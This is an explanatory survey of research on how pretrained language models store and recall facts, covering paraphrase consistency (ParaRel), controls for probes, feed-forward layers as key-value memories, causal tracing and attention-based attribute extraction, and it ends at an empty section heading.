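If a model holds a fact the way a knowledge base does, rewording the question should not change the answer. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel to test this. ParaRel is a set of 328 templates for 38 relations, and each relation has between 2 and 20 templates with the same meaning. Annotators who checked a sample agreed that the templates were paraphrases 95.5% of the time.

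Consistency is the share of template pairs that lead to the same answer. A relation with n templates gives n(n−1)/2 pairs for each subject. The following answers come from BERT-large, with three templates per subject:

| Subject and relation | Answers | Matching pairs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adriaan Pauw, born in | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0 of 3 | Amsterdam |
| Nissan Livina Geniss, produced by | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 | Nissan |
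| Yahoo! Messenger, developed by | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 | Yahoo |
| Wales, capital | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 | Cardiff |

Elazar and colleagues measured consistency only for the 31 relations that allow one correct object per subject, because two different answers to "Greece shares a border with ___" can both be right. They also made the task easier by limiting the model's answers to objects that occur in the data for that relation.

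BERT-large was the most consistent of the models tested, with a consistency of 61.1%. It gave the correct answer to LAMA's original template for 48.1% of the facts, to at least one template for 65.7%, and to every template for 29.5%. The same parameters can therefore score 66% or 30%, depending on how many wordings have to succeed. The higher figure can include lucky guesses, because every extra template gives the model another chance, while the lower one can exclude a fact because of a single awkward template.

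They then tried to reduce the inconsistency by continuing BERT-base's training with an extra penalty for giving different probabilities to the possible answers when the wording changed. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts that the model got right with every template rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Extra training on the templates without the penalty produced about half of the consistency gain.

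In one experiment, training a model with a penalty for inconsistent answers, but without ordinary masked-word training, raised consistency to 80.8% and lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 16.9%. A model can become consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time. It can also be consistently right by luck, for example by answering "French" in every wording because it associates the name "Jean" with French.

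Newer models also change their answers when the wording changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They generated paraphrases with GPT-4.1-mini and kept only those that passed two automatic checks for identical meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of a sample. The models always gave their most probable output, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

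Rewording the questions barely changed average accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. Results on individual questions varied much more. In the worst cases, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across wordings for 23% of questions, and 47% of paraphrase sets produced conflicting results.

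Some of these conflicts involve no correct answer. Faghih and colleagues marked each reply to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-3.5's result with the original wording differed from its majority result on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions, but it was right on only 9.1% with the original wording and 6.8% by majority. Even if it never answered the same question correctly both ways, conflicts involving a correct answer could cover at most 15.9% of the questions, so at least 5.9% must have changed between a wrong answer and no answer.

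Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave several models paraphrased benchmark questions, and in 15% to 30% of cases a model chose at least two different answers.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with each question worded both close to the source text and more naturally. None of its 104 statistical tests found a significant difference in performance between the two wordings. But these tests compared the overall distributions of scores. If rewording raises scores on some facts and lowers them on about as many others, the distribution stays the same, as the average did for GPT-4.1. The paper still counts a fact as known only if the model answers correctly across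 wordings and in both directions of the relation.

### Controls a probe needs

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) showed how much these controls can matter. It examined 1,209 factual sentences that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, completes correctly. Other researchers had treated these as known facts in studies of how the model recalls information. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of the completions probably relied on cues such as names, and that 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model probably had not memorised them.

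Saynova and colleagues combined several controls in a procedure called PrISM. To count as exact recall, an answer has to be correct and appear among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. The subject's name must not contain or suggest the answer, and the template must not favour it. The subject also has to be popular enough, judged by Wikipedia page views, that the model probably learned the fact. Across seven relations, 191 facts passed for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model from Meta. The thresholds were set strictly to get clean examples, so these counts are not estimates of how much the models know.

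Evidence that a model holds a single fact therefore needs at least three checks. The model should answer correctly in several natural wordings chosen in advance. It should not give the same answer when the subject is missing. It also should not copy the answer from the subject's name or, if the subject is a person, give the same answer for an invented person with a similar name. A score over many facts also needs a balanced set of answers, or a separate average for each distinct answer, so that common answers don't inflate it. If researchers trained the prompt, they should also train it on a randomised copy of the model, and report results separately for facts that can be predicted from the training examples.

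A fact that fails one of these checks may still be in the parameters. GPT-2 XL could complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because her name sounds Swedish, even if it also stores the fact. The answer would be the same whether or not it stores the fact, so finding out requires looking inside the network.

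## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Much of the search for stored facts has focused on feed-forward layers, which also hold most of a model's parameters. If each position's vector has length d, a standard attention layer has four d × d matrices, or 4d² parameters, and a standard feed-forward layer has two 4d × d matrices, or 8d². Feed-forward layers therefore hold about two thirds of each block's parameters. Newer models use three smaller matrices in each feed-forward layer, but Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, put the total at about 8d² there too.

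*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposes that these layers work as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the text and the second holds what to add to the prediction when a pattern appears.

### The formula

Let x be the vector that enters the layer at one position. Apart from constant terms called biases, the layer computes

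FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

K and V are the two weight matrices, each with one row per unit. The non-linearity f is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The product x·Kᵀ is a list of dot products, one for each row of K, so the same formula can be written row by row:

FF(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

The row kᵢ is a key, the row vᵢ is its value, and mᵢ is the memory coefficient. A key and its value form a memory cell, which many papers call a neuron. The dot product is large when x points in a similar direction to the key, so the key acts as a pattern detector. The coefficient then sets how much of the value the layer adds to its output.

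Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues had proposed an explicit neural memory in 2015. It computes

MN(x) = softmax(x·Kᵀ)·V

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that sum to one, by dividing each exp(x·kᵢ) by the sum of these exponentials over all keys. The two formulas differ only in this normalisation. With softmax, a better match with one key reduces the coefficients of all the others. With ReLU, each coefficient depends only on its own key, can be any size, and is often exactly zero.

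Attention also takes a weighted sum of values, but it computes its keys and values from the text in the model's context. *Locas* (Lu, Liang et al., 2026) describes the feed-forward layer as attention over a fixed set of keys and values in the parameters. The layer can therefore contribute information that the prompt doesn't contain.

The formula is still standard in current work, such as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026). But it only rewrites the layer and applies equally to a network with random parameters, so only experiments can show what the cells of a trained model hold.

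### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three cells and takes vectors of two numbers as input. After the text "Dante was born in", the input is x = (2, 1).

| Cell | Key k | x·k | Coefficient after ReLU | Value v | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The layer's output is the sum of the contributions, (2, 2). With softmax, the coefficients would be 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so cell 3 would also contribute a little.

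To see what this output does to the prediction, we can use the model's last step, which scores each word by taking the dot product with that word's vector. Here the vocabulary has four words:

| Word | Word vector | Value 1 alone | Value 2 alone | Layer output | Input x | Input plus output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Ravenna | (2, −1) | 2 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
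| 1265 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| the | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Cell 1 might respond to Dante, with a value that ranks Ravenna, where he died, above Florence. Cell 2 might respond to "born in", with a value that ranks the year 1265 first. Neither cell has Florence as its top word, but the layer's output does, because Florence gets a positive score from both. Florence and Ravenna each had a score of 3 before the layer. The residual stream adds the layer's output to its input, which puts Florence ahead 7 to 5.

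### What triggers the keys

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 keys, for a total of 65,536. The team randomly sampled ten keys per layer, 160 in all, and calculated each key's coefficient for every prefix of every training sentence. Graduate students then read the 25 prefixes that triggered each key most strongly and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them.

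They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted a pattern. These are some of the keys:

| Layer | Pattern | Text that triggers the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | "Two weeks later, he came off the substitutes" |
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
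| 10 | Being part of something | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 13 | Ends with a time range | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
| 16 | Television shows | "Time shifting viewing added 57 percent to the episode's" |

In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. In layers 10 to 16, more were semantic, meaning the texts shared a topic but not necessarily any words. The team checked this on 1,600 keys by deleting one word from the texts that triggered them. Deleting the last word changed the coefficient more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

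These results describe only the texts that trigger each key most strongly. A key that responds most strongly to television shows may respond more weakly to many other things, and the top 25 examples from a collection of this size would not reveal these weaker responses. One person labelled each key, and three matching texts out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern, which is a lenient standard.

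### Reading values as word distributions

A value has the same length as the vectors in the residual stream, so it can be scored against the vocabulary as in the worked example. Geva and colleagues did this for every value and used softmax to turn the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = softmax(vᵢ·E)

where E holds the word vectors. The probabilities themselves mean little, because the layer multiplies the value by a coefficient that changes from text to text. With ReLU, however, the coefficient is never negative, so the ranking of the words stays the same.

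If a cell links a pattern to the word that follows it, the top word of its value should match the next word in the texts that trigger its key. The team tested this using the text that triggered each key most strongly. In layers 1 to 10, the words almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random word from the vocabulary.

The upper-layer values hold some information about the next word. But a random word, which matches only 0.0004% of the time, is a weak baseline, because a value that always ranked "the" first would match far more often. Even in the best layer, the top-ranked word was wrong in more than 96% of the cells.

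The most confident values more often predicted the word that followed their keys' triggers. Of the 100 values that gave the highest probability to their top word, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top word followed at least one of the key's 50 strongest triggers. One value's top word was "part", which followed 92% of its key's triggers, as in "owing in large part". Another's was "line", which followed 84%, as in "ship of the line".

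The rate in the lower layers may be low because scoring a value against the output vocabulary assumes that the layer represents information in the same way as the model's last step. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of language models, identifies this assumption as the main limitation of the approach. For example, a value in layer 3 might hold information that layer 4 uses but that doesn't correspond to any word.

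In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) sampled ten values per layer from the same 16-layer model and from a 12-layer version of GPT-2. Graduate students then searched the 30 highest-scoring words of each value, not just the top one, for a common theme. One GPT-2 value had "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi" near the top, and another had "which, whose, whom, where". In the 16-layer Wikipedia model, one value gave high scores to pronouns and another to groups of people, such as policymakers and Ohioans.

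The team also gave the students random vectors, which the 2020 study had not done for the keys. The table shows the share of high-scoring words that belonged to a theme.

| Vectors | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The figures for values and whole-layer outputs leave out themes made up only of common function words or punctuation. People found some themes even in random lists, but they found more than twice as many in the values. This test gave positive results in all layers, unlike the test of top words. Single values were also easier to interpret than the outputs of whole layers, which add up hundreds of values.

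### How cells combine into a prediction

Geva, Schuster and colleagues ran 4,000 pieces of new text through the Wikipedia model and found that an input typically activated 10% to 50% of the cells in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000 cells, counting a cell as active if its coefficient was above zero. In every layer, the top word of the combined output was not the top word of any individual value in at least 68% of cases.

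When at least one cell did agree with its layer, the word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the text was shorter than five tokens in 43%. The team suggested that single cells may hold the answers for very common patterns, while other predictions need many cells together.

The layers also combine their outputs through the residual stream. In about a third of cases, the model's final choice was already the residual stream's top word in the lowest few layers. A feed-forward layer's top word usually differed from the residual stream's, but the residual stream's word usually stayed on top after the two were added. When the top word did change, the new one was rarely the feed-forward layer's top word. It was more often a third word that scored well in both, as Florence does in the worked example.

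Geva, Schuster and colleagues suggested that feed-forward layers might work by vetoing the current favourite. The 2022 study tested this idea by examining how single cells change a word's probability. For a word w with vector e_w, adding one cell's contribution mv to the residual stream x gives

p(w) ∝ exp(e_w·x) · exp(m(e_w·v))

Each cell therefore multiplies the unnormalised probability of w by a factor that depends on a fixed score, e_w·v, and on the coefficient m, which varies with the text. In the worked example, cell 1 multiplies Ravenna's unnormalised probability by e⁴ and Florence's by e².

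Geva, Caciularu and colleagues examined the ten cells with the largest contributions in each layer for 2,000 pieces of text. In a 24-layer GPT-2, when a word rose to first place and stayed there, the highest score it received from one of these cells averaged 8.5 and the lowest −4.9. When a word lost first place, the highest and lowest averaged 4.0 and −3.6, and its mean score was close to zero. Words mostly lost first place because the cells raised other words' scores above theirs, which counts against the veto idea. In the last few layers, however, some cells strongly lowered the leading word's score.

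The team also changed the coefficients. They found ten GPT-2 values that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", fixed their coefficients at 3, and gave the model 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, although the model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. This is stronger evidence of what a value does than a list of its high-scoring words. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) similarly notes that scoring a value against the vocabulary gives only a correlation, while fixing its coefficient and measuring the output tests its effect.

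### Cells in newer models

The early studies used small models, and most current models have a different kind of feed-forward layer. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain, a cell in a gated layer has two vectors that read the input. Its coefficient is

m = Swish(g·x) · (k·x)

where g is the second reading vector, called the gate, and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. The product can be negative, in which case the layer subtracts the value. The same cell can then promote a group of words in one text and suppress it in another, so the list of high-scoring words tells only half of what the cell does.

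Gerstner and Schütze compared the reading vectors with the values in 12 models. In the early and middle layers, many neurons added a vector similar to the one they detected. In the last layers, more neurons reduced the vector they detected. They link the first group to an early step in factual recall, when the model gathers information about the subject, but did not test this by switching neurons off.

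Models use their feed-forward neurons unevenly. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that more than 70% of the neurons in some early layers of a 66-billion-parameter model were "dead", meaning that they never activated. Many of the others responded to one particular token or short phrase. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons that respond to many unrelated inputs. This lets a layer represent more phrases than it has dimensions, but it also means that a neuron often has no single meaning.

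To get around this problem, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares these features with the original cells. In one automatic test, a language model describes a feature or cell in words and then uses the description to predict where it will be active. In the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the cells scored 0.71 and the autoencoder's features 0.78. The scale is hard to interpret, because a network with random parameters scored 0.68.

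One of the researchers also labelled 50 cells and 50 autoencoder features without being told which was which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the cells and 35 of the features. This is much less encouraging than the 2020 result, in which every key had a pattern, but the standards differed, since the 2020 annotators needed only three similar texts out of 25. The newer labelling may not have been fully blind, because in a separate task the annotator recognised 86% of the cells by the size and spread of their activations.

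Ye and colleagues also kept only the ten most active cells at each position. The description score rose to 0.77, close to the autoencoder's, but the ten cells accounted for only 16% of the variation in the layer's output. Most of what the layer adds comes from less active cells that are harder to describe.

Specific tasks may still depend on relatively few cells. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 cells in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct singular or plural verb when they held every other cell at its average activation. For this task, single cells worked about as well as autoencoder features.

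### Text patterns or facts

To hold the triple (Dante, born in, Florence), a single cell would need a key that responds to texts about Dante's birthplace and a value that promotes "Florence". Geva's teams did not look for such cells in either study, and the patterns they found were mostly phrases, grammatical forms and topics. For example, a cell that continues "ship of the" with "line" has learned a regularity of English, while one that promotes drinks has learned a category.

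It is hard to tell which cells hold a fact, because a cell can be necessary for a correct answer without holding the fact. In the worked example, if we switch off cell 2, Ravenna scores 7 and Florence 5, so the model gives the wrong birthplace. But cell 2 responds to "born in" whoever the subject is, and its value contains nothing specific to Dante.

Arora and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and identified 257 neurons that contributed strongly to its answer, Austin. When they suppressed a small group of these related to Texas, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, they could also make the model name the state instead of its capital by changing the activation of one neuron associated with state capitals. That neuron affects the type of answer across many states, so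 it can't be where the model stores the fact about Austin.

Later researchers used the key-value account to search for "knowledge neurons" that hold particular facts, and to edit facts by changing feed-forward parameters. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron that mattered for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the words' probabilities. The method therefore finds grammatical patterns as readily as facts. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. That conclusion depends partly on what counts as knowledge, since they expect a model to still produce a stored fact when the wording changes or the relation is reversed.

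Jaiswal and colleagues at Apple built a new type of model in which each feed-forward layer receives only the current token, not its context. The layer's output for a given token is always the same, so a developer can calculate it in advance. When the researchers halved the feed-forward layers' contribution in a model with about a billion parameters, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 51.6% to 31.7%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a scene, fell only from 37.2% to 33.0%.

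The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers matter more for recall than for reasoning, but part of the difference may come from the tests. Each question on Winogrande, one of their reasoning tests, has two options, and the intact model scored 52.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall. The result may also not apply to ordinary models, whose feed-forward layers receive information from the whole preceding text.

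Experts still disagree about what role these layers play in storing facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which builds feed-forward layers designed to store facts, calls the work on finding and editing facts strong evidence that large language models store facts in these layers. But *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes small trained models in which the vector for each subject already contains all of its attributes, and the feed-forward layer picks out the one that the question asks for.

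To test this, the researchers replaced every fact with a new random one, wrote the new facts into the subject vectors, and left the feed-forward layer unchanged. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without retraining, so the feed-forward layer could not have been holding the old answers. The experiment used artificial facts and small models. It shows that a feed-forward layer can be essential for recalling facts stored elsewhere, but not that large language models divide storage and recall in the same way.

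## How a stored fact becomes an answer

Researchers can find out where a trained language model gets a fact by changing its internal vectors while it processes a prompt and checking whether the answer changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 transformer blocks, each called a layer and numbered from 0 to 47.

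If each word of the prompt is one token, the model computes a vector at six positions after each of 48 layers, or 288 vectors. The name "Space Needle" is at the start of the prompt, but the model computes its answer from the final layer's vector at "downtown". Somewhere among the 288 vectors, the model has to connect the name with Seattle and move the result to that position.

### Causal tracing

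Meng and colleagues looked for the vectors that matter most with a method called causal tracing, which uses three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
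3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved vector at one position and layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

They repeat the third run for each position and layer. The indirect effect of a vector is the probability that it brings back:

IE = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the correct word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted runs, a drop of 18.6 points before rounding. Some of the remaining 8.5% may come from the rest of the sentence, since "is in downtown" suggests a large American city.

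Two groups of vectors had large effects. One was at the last position in the final layers, as expected. The other was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the single vector in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. The last token of the subject is the first position where the model has the whole name, since at "Space" the sentence could still be about the Space Shuttle.

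The team then restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position of the prompt, where restoring ten layers centred on layer 32 recovered about 8 points.

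In a further test, they restored a clean vector at the subject but kept the later feed-forward outputs at that position corrupted. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The lowest layers therefore help mainly by giving the middle feed-forward layers the right input. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not have a similar effect.

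Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers receive a vector representing the subject and add properties of that subject to it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position. They tested this further by editing the feed-forward layers.

Causal tracing alone is weaker evidence about storage. The vector at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so restoring it shows that useful information has arrived by then, but not which parameters it came from. The method also needs strong noise, because when the team used much weaker noise, the model still answered almost as well as before, leaving too little lost probability to recover. But the basic pattern also appeared in smaller versions of GPT-2 and in two larger open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Early attention at the subject's last token played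 a larger part in those two models than in GPT-2 XL.

### From the subject to the requested attribute

A property of the Space Needle is not yet an answer, because the tower also has a height, an architect and an opening year. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J select the right one. They concluded that recall has three steps:

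1. Early layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, here "is in downtown", to the last position.
3. Attention heads in higher layers use this information to extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

Their main tool, attention knockout, cuts the connection between two positions. The researchers replaced the relevant attention score with −∞ before the softmax that computes the head's weights, so the weight became zero. They did this for a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer could otherwise pass through the next.

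In the middle to upper layers, cutting the last position off from the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In earlier layers, cutting it off from the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the information from the subject does, which supports the second step. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the sentence.

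For the first step, the team compared the vector at the subject's last token with the model's vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They measured what share of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". When they set the feed-forward outputs at this position to zero in ten consecutive early layers, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

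In a prompt like the one about the Space Needle, the relation comes after the subject, so at "Needle" the model has no information about which attribute will be needed. It therefore has to add many attributes at this stage. However, a word that appears near the subject on Wikipedia is not always a fact about it. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand".

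For the third step, the team checked whether the output of an attention layer at the last position, scored against the vocabulary, had the model's final answer as its top token. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. Blocking attention made it much rarer:

| What the last position could attend to | Prompts where attention extracted the answer |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% |
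| Everything except the subject | 30.2% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% |
| Only the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% |

Extraction does more than copy the top-ranked attribute from the subject's vector. When extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector but first in the attention output. Extraction also depends on the first step, since replacing the subject's vectors with versions from earlier layers cut the extraction rate by up to half.

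Feed-forward layers at the last position extracted the answer in 31.3% of prompts, so attention is the main route but not the only one. In 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's extraction cases and 39.3% of GPT-J's, the parameters of an attention head linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer, so some heads may hold part of the fact alongside the feed-forward layers.

Some details are in doubt because scoring a middle-layer vector against the vocabulary is only approximate, and because information can move between positions before the layers where the researchers block it. Their GPT-2 XL prompts also appear to be the same ones that Saynova and colleagues later examined. If so, many of the answers probably relied on cues such as the subject's name, and the three steps may partly describe educated guessing.

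### Several weak contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that the extraction step in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, is less selective than the three-step account suggests. They used prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they calculated how much it added to the score for "Italy". They also split each head's contribution according to the position it came from, and found four mechanisms at the last position:

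- Subject heads attend mainly to "The Colosseum" and raise the scores of its attributes, such as "Rome" and "Italy".
- Relation heads attend mainly to "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- Feed-forward layers also raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the correct one.

"Italy" comes first because it gains from all of these, even though a single head may rank another word higher. The researchers compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. The score starts at −1.5 and rises by 1 if the number is even and by 1 if it is a multiple of 3. The number 12 scores 0.5, 8 and 9 each score −0.5, and 7 scores −1.5, so only multiples of 6 end up above zero.

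Subject heads often contribute irrelevant attributes. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head raises the score of "basketball". This explains why some words ranked just below the answer are true of the subject but irrelevant to the question, while others are of the right type but belong to other subjects. Relation heads could also account for answers that come mostly from the template, like those Cao and colleagues found in BERT, although BERT has a different architecture.

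Chughtai and colleagues wrote a small set of prompts by hand and counted an answer as correct if it ranked in the model's top ten. They looked only briefly at GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, where they found similar mechanisms. Their early results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Separating the request from the answer

Both accounts leave open what the vector at the last position contains at each layer. It could hold the answer, or only the information that later layers need to find it. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, call the second kind of information "routing" and the knowledge that supports the answer "content". They tried to separate the two with questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?"

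They began with Qwen-2.5-3B, Alibaba's 36-layer model. First, they averaged the last-position vectors for countries on the same continent and used the differences between these averages as a measure of content. Next, they subtracted the vector for a question about China from the vector for the same question about Kenya. From the result, they removed the content and a component that the model uses to choose between options in a prompt. The remaining direction distinguishes a request about Kenya from one about China.

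The researchers then deleted or reversed this direction and compared the damage with that from eight random changes of the same size. The direction identified the right country on every test question in every layer, but changing it did more damage than the random changes only from layer 28 onward. The direction became stronger from layer 21, and removing content began to damage answers at layer 27, so routing in this model grows while the answer is still forming.

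The effects were modest. Reversing the direction at layer 32 made the model prefer the other country's continent on 15 of 96 questions. Deleting it weakened the model's preference for the correct continent but left all 96 answers correct. Reversal also shifted the content measured at layer 36 towards the wrong continent, but the effect of deletion there was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Changing the direction can therefore steer recall, but the experiment doesn't show that recall depends on it.

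For a comparison across models, Wei and colleagues named two countries in each prompt and asked for the continent of the first or second. They used one request direction for all pairs of countries, and added Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The results differed by model:

| Model | Layers | Layers where removing content damaged answers | Pattern of routing and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36 | 27–36 | Routing strengthened before answers came to depend on content |
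| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 18–34 | The two partly overlapped |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 14–28 | No sustained range of layers where routing affected answers |

On 48 new countries, deleting the shared request direction did less damage in later layers than in earlier ones in all three models, while answers still depended on content. This suggests a handover from routing to content. But Llama's early routing effect varied with the examples the researchers used to find the direction. In Qwen, deleting a direction calculated separately for each pair of countries still had a large effect in late layers. It also changed the vector about five times as much as deleting the shared direction did, which may explain the different result. The handover may therefore appear only with one way of measuring routing.

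### Looking for the lookup in other models

Early layers add attributes to the subject's vector, but this does not explain how they look those attributes up. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer the lookup at the level of single neurons, using facts about which sports athletes play, but did not succeed.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers have to process the subject before the model can answer. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, both models should answer "German". The researchers copied the subject's vectors after a given layer into all later layers, so that the model could not process the subject any further. The earliest layer from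 which this left the answer correct was, on average, 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

They then looked for layers the model could skip. They passed the subject's vectors from one layer to a later one, and filled the skipped layers with vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. Most facts still needed several layers, but 33% of the shortest routes they found in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one. In about 80% of cases in each model, the search also found a second set of layers that could produce the answer, usually much deeper in the network. The search didn't try every combination, so there may be more such sets. It is unclear whether the models use these backup routes in normal operation.

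These results agree with the GPT studies on timing. In GPT-2, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama and Qwen models, the subject's vector contains what the model needs by the early or middle layers, and the answer forms later at the last position. This is the best-supported part of the account, but the evidence covers short prompts about single facts, in models with at most 20 billion parameters. The route may also change with the form of the question, as Elhelo and colleagues found in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

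There is less agreement on which type of layer matters most for recalling a fact. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing and the zeroing test on 17 models, using 100 facts for each. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in the GPT models and in most of the Llama models. In Qwen models, early attention layers also had large effects at the subject's last token. DeepSeek models built on Qwen or Llama mostly behaved like the originals.

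Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers, but their own results contradict this. When they restored the subject's vector in Qwen-2.5-1.5B while keeping the most important attention layer corrupted, the effect fell by only 8%. Doing the same with a feed-forward layer cut it by 84%. Setting early attention outputs to zero did greatly reduce the number of words related to the subject, but that could be because early attention also combines the parts of a name, such as "Space" and "Needle", at the subject's last token. Without that step, a feed-forward layer would receive an incomplete name and could fail to retrieve a fact it holds.

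## Whether a fact has a location that can be edited

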